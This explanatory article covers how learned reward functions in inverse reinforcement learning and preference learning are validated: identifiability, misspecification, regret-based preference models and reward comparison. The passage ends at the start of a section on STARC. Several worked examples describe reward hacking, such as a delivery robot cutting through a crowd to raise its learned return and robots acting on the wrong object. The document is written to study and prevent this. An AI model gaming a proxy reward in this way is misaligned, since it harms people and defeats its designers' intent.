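# Validating learned reward functions against intended criteria in inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

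## What is a learned reward function, and what counts as matching the intention behind it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program or a language model, learns by trial and error to collect a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. A reward function is the rule that calculates this number from the situation, what the agent did and what happened next. In an Atari game, the designers can write a rule that gives one point of reward for each point scored. The reward is harder to specify for most practical tasks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot pushing a peg into a hole. If the robot has only camera images to go by, engineers usually have to learn the reward function even for this task, rather than write it by hand.

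A learned reward function is fitted to data from people, either recordings of someone doing the task or judgements about which of two attempts was better. The function can fit this data well and still fail to express what those people meant, so validating it means checking whether it matches their intention.

### States, actions, policies and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Lambert (2025) introduces in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the example of a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". The transition function gives the probability of each next state. The physics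 of the room determine this function, and the thermostat cannot change it.

A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If the room passes through 66, 69 and 70 degrees, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The return usually depends partly on chance, so the value of a policy π is its expected return, written J(π). An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

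### Two ways to learn a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this problem by inferring the reward behind someone's actions in a known environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every such method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Because people make mistakes, many methods instead assume "Boltzmann rationality", under which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the best expected return still available after taking a in s, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. With β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. An IRL algorithm then looks for a reward that would make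 the recorded actions likely under the assumed model. Usually, more than one reward fits. In the extreme case, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour unless the method adds an assumption to rule it out.

Preference learning starts from comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fits a neural network to people's choices between short stretches of an agent's behaviour while training the agent on the network's current output.

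The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, the probability that a judge picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the judge picks A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because the formula depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for the choice the judge made. That penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. If many judges see the pair and three in four pick A, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.1. For whole trajectories, the formula uses returns instead of scores.

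The model assumes that judges err in one particular way, more often when the scores are close. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call this assumption limiting and also use a noiseless alternative, in which judges always prefer the item with the higher return. Under that alternative, how often judges disagree does not show how much better one item is.

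### Reward models and composite rewards

For language models, the fitted network is called a reward model. Lambert explains that engineers commonly build one by adding a small layer to an existing language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response. He treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, with no discounting. Sun and van der Schaar divide the same process into smaller steps, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Everything in this decision process is known except the reward. This description also lets researchers apply IRL to language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) treat a trained model's outputs as expert demonstrations and infer a reward from them.

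In robotics, rewards are more often composite, usually a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, as in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Each component may itself be a complicated function of the state. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), a robot moving among pedestrians receives 1 for reaching its goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an object. Smaller terms reward progress (weight 0.03) and penalise fast turning (weight 0.0075).

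Such weights reflect partly what the designers want the system to do and partly what makes training work. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a small two-legged robot loses 0.5 reward whenever it touches the wall of a maze. Its designers chose a moderate penalty because a heavier one would keep the robot from learning to go through gaps, and a lighter one would let it scrape along the walls. They also added a tiny bonus for moving, since the robot could otherwise avoid every collision by standing still.

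### Intention, reward and behaviour

It therefore helps to distinguish the intended criterion, the reward function, and the behaviour of the policy that training produces. The intended criterion is what the designers or experts want the reward to express, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward function, or proxy reward, is the formula or network used in training. These are easy to confuse. A team that watches its robot deliver parcels can't infer from this that the reward is right, and even a right reward wouldn't guarantee that the robot will do what the team wants next month.

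There may be no reward function that expresses the criterion exactly. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can represent a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. One condition, continuity, requires that when one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. A designer who would not accept any chance of injuring a pedestrian, however small, in exchange for a delivery violates this condition. The definitions of matching below assume that the criterion can be written as a reward, which is a simplification for some real criteria.

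### Three strengths of match

Consider an invented delivery robot whose reward has a progress term, an energy penalty and a collision penalty. It has a careful route through side streets, a short cut across a crowded square, and the option of staying at the depot. Suppose the designers' criterion corresponds to weights of 10 for progress, 1 for each unit of energy and 20 for each collision, while the learned reward has a collision weight of only 5. Leaving out discounting, one trip comes to this:

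| Policy | Progress | Energy | Collisions | Intended return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Short cut | 1 | 2 | 1 | −12 | 3 |
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strictest standard requires the learned reward to give the same value as the intended one everywhere. The learned reward fails this standard, but so would many harmless rewards. For example, doubling all the intended weights changes the numbers without changing any decision. Numerical closeness is also weak evidence of a match. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward scaled down to almost nothing is numerically very close to its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

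A more useful standard is that the learned reward and the intended criterion rank all policies in the same order by expected return. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant preserves this ranking, and so does potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. Our robot's reward also fails this standard, because it ranks the short cut above the depot.

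To rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones, a learned reward must get the trade-offs right as well as the order of a few familiar cases. Raising the learned collision weight to 13 gives the short cut a return of −5, which puts the three rows in the right order. But if a robot tosses a coin to choose between the careful route and the short cut, its expected return is 0.5 under this repaired reward, which is better than staying at the depot, and −3 under the intended criterion, which is much worse.

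The weakest standard requires only that the learned and intended rewards have the same best policy. The original learned reward, with its collision weight of 5, meets this standard because the careful route ranks first in both columns. Rewards that rank all policies identically also have the same best policies, but rewards with the same best policies can rank the remaining policies differently.

How much the difference matters depends on the robot's environment and training. If roadworks close the side streets, a robot optimised for the learned reward will cut through the crowd, when the designers would have wanted it to stay put. Its regret, the return lost under the intended criterion, is 12. This example follows a pattern in Gleave and colleagues, where a user prefers A to B to C, the learned reward ranks A over C over B, and nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable. The robot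 may also cut through the crowd when the side streets are open, because training often stops short of the optimum and can produce the second-best policy under the learned reward. Matching the best policy is enough only if the environment stays fixed and training reliably finds that policy, which are strong assumptions.

### Why watching the trained agent is not enough

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, and it can make a reward look better or worse than it is.

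If the trained robot never leaves the depot, the reward may be at fault. With an energy weight of 3 and a collision weight of 5, the careful route returns −2 and the short cut −1, so staying parked is the best policy. The reward may instead be the one in the table, with training having never found a successful delivery. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but comparing returns under the learned reward can help tell them apart. The comparison is between the trained policy and a trajectory that everyone agrees is good and that the robot could have followed. If the good trajectory has the higher return, training fell short, though the reward may also be wrong in other places. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward ranks the two wrongly.

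A wrong learned reward is harder to detect when the policy trained on it behaves well. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted a reward for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block. Roughly speaking, the fitted function instead returned 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 if none was. Since an agent standing on the goal hides it, the two rules agree in ordinary play. Policies trained on the wrong rule earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the right one, even in a second version of the world with two goals. But if the world contained an object that deleted every goal block when touched, the best policy for the learned reward would be to touch it.

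Other difficulties come from the training process. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the algorithm, network architecture and computing budget among the factors that may change the evaluation result for the same reward model. The evaluation also relies on human approval, which the reward model was trained on. If annotators reward a confident tone in the training data, they will probably reward it again in the evaluation. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that being unable to tell a faulty reward from faulty training is itself a hazard in safety-critical settings.

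### Checks before, during and after training

Some checks need no trained policy, and these should come first because they take little effort and test the reward in isolation. In the table above, for example, an expert's judgement that staying at the depot is better than hitting a pedestrian exposes the faulty collision weight before the robot moves. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most practitioners instead adjust a reward by trial and error, according to how agents trained on it behave. That is slow in a simulator and may be unacceptable outside one. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose test cases include pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, fit their rewards to preferences between imagined outcomes.

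A second early check is to score the initial policy's failures before optimisation begins. *CriticHack* (2026) examines learned rewards that score a robot's work from images. Most of the initial policy's failures make little progress and score low, but handling the wrong object looks like progress and scores higher. Optimisation therefore turns low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-object failures. The initial scores show in advance where this will happen.

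The same finding suggests that kinds of failure should be counted separately during training, as should the components of a composite reward. In *CriticHack*, the task success rate could rise while the robot also acted on the wrong object more often, and a success curve alone would not have shown those errors. When the delivery robot moves from the depot to the short cut, its learned return rises from 0 to 3 while its intended return falls from 0 to −12. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended criterion. A plot of the total learned return would show only improvement, but the collision count would have revealed the problem.

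Rollouts are still useful after training, preferably in altered environments as well as the original one. Another test is to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that rewards learned alongside one policy can fail to train another. A plausible explanation is that such a reward only had to be accurate in the situations its first policy encountered, and an untrained policy encounters different ones. How severe the failures are could depend on the reward model's design and the mix of trajectories in its data, so successful retraining in one set-up is weak evidence that retraining will succeed in another.

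## Can the intended reward be recovered from behaviour or preferences?

Behaviour and preferences usually determine the intended reward only partially, however much data people supply. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. If several reward functions would still fit, no test on the same kind of data can show which one the designers intended.

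When Ng and Russell introduced the IRL problem in 2000, they noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Ruling out that one reward still leaves much larger families of rewards that fit the same behaviour.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Potential shaping generates one such family. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

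r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel:

G′ = (r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = G − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted shaping terms are added up along a trajectory, the +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Discounting shrinks the last remaining term to zero, or, in a task that ends, the final state has a potential of zero. Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so shaping changes when reward arrives but not how policies compare.

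For an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, it is possible to write down every reward that fits. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, uses a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational expert, one who maximises return plus a bonus for keeping choices varied. With β = 1, this expert's choices follow

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. Write V(s) for the logarithm of that sum, which is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E denotes the average over possible next states. Substituting and rearranging gives

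r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γE[V(s′)] + V(s).

Demonstrations reveal π, but nobody observes V. Now replace V with any function of the state, ν:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s)

This reward produces the policy π whatever ν is. Its Q(s,a) equals log π(a|s) + ν(s), and because ν(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect the action probabilities. Any two rewards of this form differ by potential shaping. In 2002, economists proved the converse, that if two rewards depend only on the state and action and produce the same choices, they differ only by potential shaping.

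In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of ν, one for each state. Demonstrations show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of that advantage is immediate reward and how much comes later.

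One remedy is to fix the reward of one action in each state beforehand, as an anchor. Economists who studied when a bus company replaces its engines took the cost of a new engine as given and inferred the rest. Kang shows that with these anchors, the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine every other reward. The choice of anchor doesn't affect behaviour in the same environment, so behaviour there can't reveal a wrong anchor.

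Adversarial IRL instead tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. Kang finds that it can separate them only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are well enough connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

### A shaped reward in a changed environment

A small example shows why this ambiguity can matter. An agent starts in state A. Going left leads to state X, going right leads to state Y, and both X and Y then repeat forever. The discount factor is 0.5. Two rewards for this world are:

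| Reward | Left from A | Right from A | Each step in X | Each step in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Under the original reward, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, staying in Y forever is worth −2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = −4. Going right therefore earns 2 at once plus 0.5 × (−4) later, which is 0, while left is still worth 1. An expert with either reward would go left equally often, about 73% of the time in the model above, even though the expert with the shaped reward would enjoy going right but dislikes Y, while the expert with the original reward has no particular interest in going right.

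Now suppose someone reroutes the right-hand path to X. Under the original reward, left is still worth 1 and right 0. Under the shaped reward, right is worth 2, because the agent no longer incurs the penalty for being in Y. The two rewards now have different optimal actions, although no number of demonstrations in the first world could have distinguished them.

Anchors can fail in the same way. If the shaped reward is the true one and a researcher fixes the reward for left at 1 and the rewards for X and Y at 0 because nothing seems to happen there, the demonstrations will imply that the reward for right is 0. The learned reward will fit the demonstrations perfectly but give the wrong prediction for the rerouted world.

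The shaping formula with Φ depends on the next state. If the learned reward followed it, the reward for going right would fall from 2 to 0 when the path led to X, and the ranking of policies would stay the same. The reward in the table depends on the action instead. The two versions are indistinguishable in the original world because going right never leads to X there, so the data don't constrain the reward for that transition.

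Different rewards can also have the same effect on every policy when transitions involve chance. If a robot's action leads to a dry floor or a wet floor with equal probability, a reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 100 for dry and −100 for wet, so the two are interchangeable. In a building where the floor is dry 51% of the time, the second reward averages 2 instead of 0, and with values of 10,000 and −10,000 it would average 200. A tiny change in the environment can therefore change the average by any amount. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for all the standard behavioural models. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, some of the rewards that fitted the old demonstrations equally well disagree as much as possible about policies in the new environment.

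That is a worst case, and a typical algorithm wouldn't necessarily learn such a reward. But a team that learns a reward in a simulator and uses it on a real machine is relying on the algorithm's built-in bias toward some rewards over others, as well as on the data.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse and colleagues, compares kinds of data by asking which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same. Data are sufficient for a purpose if none of those changes would alter the result. Shaping, for example, is harmless to someone who wants the best policy in the original environment, and harmful to someone who wants to know whether the expert dislikes Y. The main results, all for unlimited data and a known discount factor, are these:

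| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including every equally good action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and any change to unreachable transitions |
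| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of any length | Multiplication by a positive constant, changes to impossible transitions and, in some environments, many other changes that keep the order of single-step rewards |

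"Noisy" here means that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Noisy comparisons provide more information than perfect ones because the judges' error rate depends on how far apart the two returns are.

Mistakes in demonstrations are also informative. An expert who always sends the delivery robot along the careful route shows that this route is best, but not whether cutting through a crowd is worse than staying at the depot. A Boltzmann-rational expert would occasionally choose wrongly, and would pick the depot far more often than the crowd. Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited data from such an expert are enough to rank all policies correctly in the original environment. Except in trivial environments, optimal demonstrations guarantee only that the best policies can be identified. Even that guarantee requires the expert to show every optimal action, because an expert who always picks the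 same one of two equally good routes appears to prefer it.

Most of the ambiguity in the table, except that left by noiseless comparisons, is therefore harmless for a team that wants an optimal policy in an unchanged environment. Combining two kinds of data helps when each rules out reward functions that the other cannot, but Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguity within one environment. A team that adds preferences to its demonstrations may gain less than it expects.

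### Three cases where preferences do not identify the reward

The usual preference model assumes that people compare the summed reward of two short segments of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that this model can fail to identify even the set of optimal policies, and describe three situations where this happens.

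Even noiseless comparisons between outcomes can fail to identify the best action, because they give the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives either 11 or -10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, by 0.5. If the 11 is changed to 9, the safe action is better by 0.5. A judge who compares outcomes would rank them in the same order in both cases, so the comparisons can't show which action is better.

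Noise solves this problem in theory, because the judge would make more errors with the smaller prize. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge would prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. No realistic dataset of human judgements would measure that difference reliably. A reward can therefore be identifiable from infinite data but impossible to recover in practice.

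Tasks that can end at different times cause another failure. In a maze where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit, adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the exit for as long as possible. Yet if judges compare segments of equal length, both sums rise by the same amount and the predicted preferences don't change. In Knox and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically unless they corrected for this problem. Many researchers avoid it by giving every episode the same length.

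This is consistent with the table, where noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward almost completely, because the available comparisons differ. Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of different lengths, including a single step compared with no steps. That comparison would show whether a step in the maze has negative or positive reward.

Comparisons between single-step segments contain no information about the discount factor, because discounting affects only later rewards. Different discount factors can make different policies optimal. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use segments of length one. The unknown discount factor doesn't matter if nothing follows the response, as in Lambert's description of the process, but it would matter for a system that has to weigh the current response against the rest of a conversation.

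### Judging decisions instead of sums

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare segments by regret, which here measures how far a segment departs from the best available decisions:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the segment σ. V*(s) is the return from acting optimally from state s onwards, and Q*(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability that a judge prefers the first of two segments is the logistic function of the second segment's regret minus the first's.

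In the maze, suppose the agent starts five steps from the exit. In one segment it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that judges choose each one half the time. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because it leaves the agent seven steps from the exit, so the agent needs nine steps in total instead of five. The regret model predicts that judges choose the first segment about 98% of the time.

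A driving example from the paper illustrates the same point. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape carries a penalty and the approaching crash does not, so the first clip has the higher sum of rewards, although few people would prefer it.

Regret identifies the optimal policies because a segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. With unlimited comparisons of all segments, the optimal segments are those that no other segment beats more than half the time. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are optimal, it also changes the order of the segments, so the comparisons can detect it. This proof establishes only the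 weakest standard of matching, which is having the same optimal policies, and it holds only if people do judge by regret.

To test that, Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earns a reward of 50, hitting a sheep brings a penalty of 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks carry small rewards or penalties. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards it produced led to better policies. But the game suits the regret model, which depends on judges who can recognise good decisions. The rules are simple enough for workers to see which moves are good, and each move has a predictable result. People who judge medical treatments or long computer programs may be unable to recognise good decisions. Where outcomes depend on luck, they may also prefer a bad decision that turned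 out well.

### When the assumed link is wrong

An algorithm is misspecified if it assumes the wrong relationship between reward and data, for example if it assumes that people add up rewards when they actually judge by regret. The identifiability results above all assume the correct relationship. Human behaviour is too complicated for any simple model to be exactly right, so in practice we need to know how much error an approximate model causes in the learned reward.

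Some misspecification is harmless. If an algorithm assumes the wrong β, the reward it infers is off by a constant factor, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate also show that an algorithm based on Boltzmann rationality will find the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best actions most often in every state, however often it takes each of the others. But the algorithm will rank all policies correctly only if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula for some β. The assumption that experts are perfectly optimal tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

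Other wrong assumptions can badly distort the learned reward even when they are only slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines algorithms that assume a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities. It measures the resulting error in the reward on a scale from 0, where the learned and true rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. For the standard behavioural models, no bound below 0.5 holds, however small the mistake in the assumption, and at 0.5 the two rewards are almost unrelated.

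For example, in the world of A, X and Y, suppose an expert has the original reward and discounts at 0.5, while the algorithm assumes 0.49. The algorithm could settle on a reward of −196 for going right and 204 for each step in Y. At a discount factor of 0.49, the stay in Y is worth 400, and 0.49 × 400 = 196, which exactly cancels the −196. Left is then worth 1 and right is worth 0, consistent with the demonstrations. At the true discount factor, the stay in Y is worth 408, half of that is 204, and going right is worth 8. The small error in γ has this effect because the rewards that were supposed to cancel are very large.

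An algorithm that penalises large numbers would probably avoid this particular reward. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of permitted rewards for this reason, but they point out that the set must still contain the true reward. Specifying the discounting precisely isn't a realistic alternative, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Errors in the recorded policy have a similar effect. An expert who values left at 0.001 more than right will choose it 50.025% of the time, and one with the opposite preference will choose it 49.975% of the time. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the recorded frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Such weak preferences may be rare, but a minimum reward size would not exclude them, because shaping can make the rewards large without strengthening the preference.

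People may also not discount at a constant rate. Many behavioural studies find that hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone considering joining a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

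A person who doesn't foresee this change buys the membership and never uses it. An IRL algorithm that assumes constant discounting has to find a reward that makes this sensible, and might infer that the person enjoys buying memberships. Someone who does foresee the change never joins, and might seem not to care about fitness. Knowing how the person discounts does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments, such a person's behaviour fits several rewards that have different optimal policies under constant discounting. This is a serious limitation if the learned reward is meant to help people act on their long-term goals more consistently than they do themselves.

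### Separating goals from mistakes

An algorithm could try to learn the behavioural model along with the reward, instead of assuming the model. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone does not contain enough information to learn both, even with a preference for simple explanations.

In their argument, behaviour is the product of a goal and a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. Someone who always goes left may want to go left and plan well, or may want to avoid going left and plan so badly that they choose the worst action every time. The person may also have no goal, only a habit. All three explanations predict the same action. Observing the person in more environments does not help, because each explanation can be extended to match whatever the person does there.

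Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the absurd ones, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A complete account of behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the habit explanation contains that information and almost nothing else. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds hardly any complexity either. A realistic account has to describe both the person's goals and the biases that interfere with them, so it may well be longer. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, learning the goal and the planner together from a single stream of behaviour always admits degenerate solutions if the algorithm favours simpler combinations of the two.

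Researchers can accept the argument and add information from elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conclude that researchers need assumptions about what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can be fairly weak. Assuming that people choose the best action more often than any other is enough to identify optimal policies under the Boltzmann model, and it excludes both the habit with no goal and the planner who always chooses the worst action. This assumption isn't always true, as the unused gym membership shows, but people can debate it and test it in particular tasks.

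Another response is to learn how people make mistakes from tasks where the goal is already known. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing goals that the researcher doesn't know. Researchers can also use psychology to build more realistic models of behaviour. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the models improve.

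Asking people what they want adds information, but their answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires assumptions about honesty, memory and self-knowledge. Learning from people may still work, since everyone infers other people's goals every day with some success. But a good fit to behaviour is no evidence for the assumption about mistakes, so anyone validating a learned reward has to examine that assumption separately.

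### More demonstrations, environments and demonstrators

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind reduces sampling error. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known terms, as many composite rewards in robotics are, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Earlier guarantees for IRL improved only with 1/√n. With ten times as many demonstrations, the bound now falls to a tenth of its value instead of about a third.

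This result measures error in the weights by how strongly each change in them affects the fit to the expert's behaviour. It therefore ignores changes that have no effect on behaviour, and more data will not correct them. The guarantee also holds when the model is misspecified, but the weights then approach the best-fitting ones in the permitted set, which need not be the ones the expert would endorse. Restricting the reward to a few known terms excludes most shaped alternatives, but it also excludes the intended reward if the designers have left out a term.

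Data from other environments can remove ambiguity that more data from the same environment cannot. In the world where the right-hand path leads to X, an expert with the original reward would still go left about 73% of the time, while one with the shaped reward would do so only about 27% of the time. Observing the expert in both worlds therefore distinguishes the two rewards. It also shows that the reward for going left is 1 higher than for going right and that X and Y have equal rewards, though it doesn't reveal the general level of either pair. Amin and colleagues in 2017 and Cao and colleagues in 2021 found that combining environments reduces the ambiguity. This suggests that a team with a limited budget would benefit more from collecting demonstrations where actions have different consequences than from only varying the starting position. The method assumes that the person's goals and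 planning stay the same across environments.

Several demonstrators can help narrow down the intended reward even if none of them is very good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a declared limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. Their method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards or leave it unchanged. The method doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes.

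A demonstrator who does something new is especially useful for narrowing the set of possible rewards. Suppose a reward function gives the same positive reward to every state-action pair that earlier demonstrators visited, and zero to all others. Those demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, so their behaviour cannot rule it out. If a newcomer spends 20% of the time on actions that nobody has shown before, the newcomer loses a fifth of the available return under this reward. Declaring the newcomer nearly optimal therefore eliminates it. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to sum to 1 over all states and actions. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs, the reward function assigns 1/50 to each, and the set is certain to shrink if the newcomer's declared loss is below 0.2/50, or 0.004.

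The true best policy scores well under the remaining rewards if either of two conditions holds. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and the declared losses are small. The second does not require any demonstrator to be near the optimum, but the demonstrators must differ enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. Methods that fit a single probabilistic model, or that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators, can retain a fixed error in cases where this approach succeeds. A ranking also doesn't help when two demonstrators are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks.

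The guarantee does not ensure that a reward in the set distinguishes good behaviour from bad. A reward that gives everything the same value satisfies every limit, because no one can do badly under it, and it makes every policy optimal, including the best one. Kim and colleagues therefore need further steps to choose a reward that makes the distinction. In experiments on a grid world and on language-model training, the resulting method did better than the alternatives they tried.

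The declared limits also have to be right. If a supervisor overestimates an operator and declares too small a loss, the method may discard the intended reward, and no later demonstration can restore it. If the limits are too generous, they rule out very little. For the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave, the limits can't come from the demonstrations alone, so someone who knows the task has to judge how good each demonstrator is.

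## How can two reward functions be compared without training an agent on each?

The simplest way to compare two rewards is to subtract one from the other for each move. In the world of A, X and Y, the original and shaped rewards differ by 2 for going right and by 2 for a step in Y, so their L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is about 2.83. But both rewards rank all policies identically in that world, so a useful measure would give 0.

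Comparing the weights of a composite reward is misleading too. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, simulated a user who puts equal weights of 0.5 on a robot's path being short and its motion being smooth. Estimated weights of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally far from the user's, but on one route the first estimate reduced the user's reward by 0.08 and the second reduced it by 0.52. With a different destination, the first reduced it by 0.17 and the second did not reduce it at all. A small change in weights may have no effect on the planned path or may move it to the other side of an obstacle, and the weights alone don't show which will happen.

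### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A better method removes the differences that cannot affect behaviour before it measures anything. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC* (short for Standardised Reward Comparison), do this in three steps:

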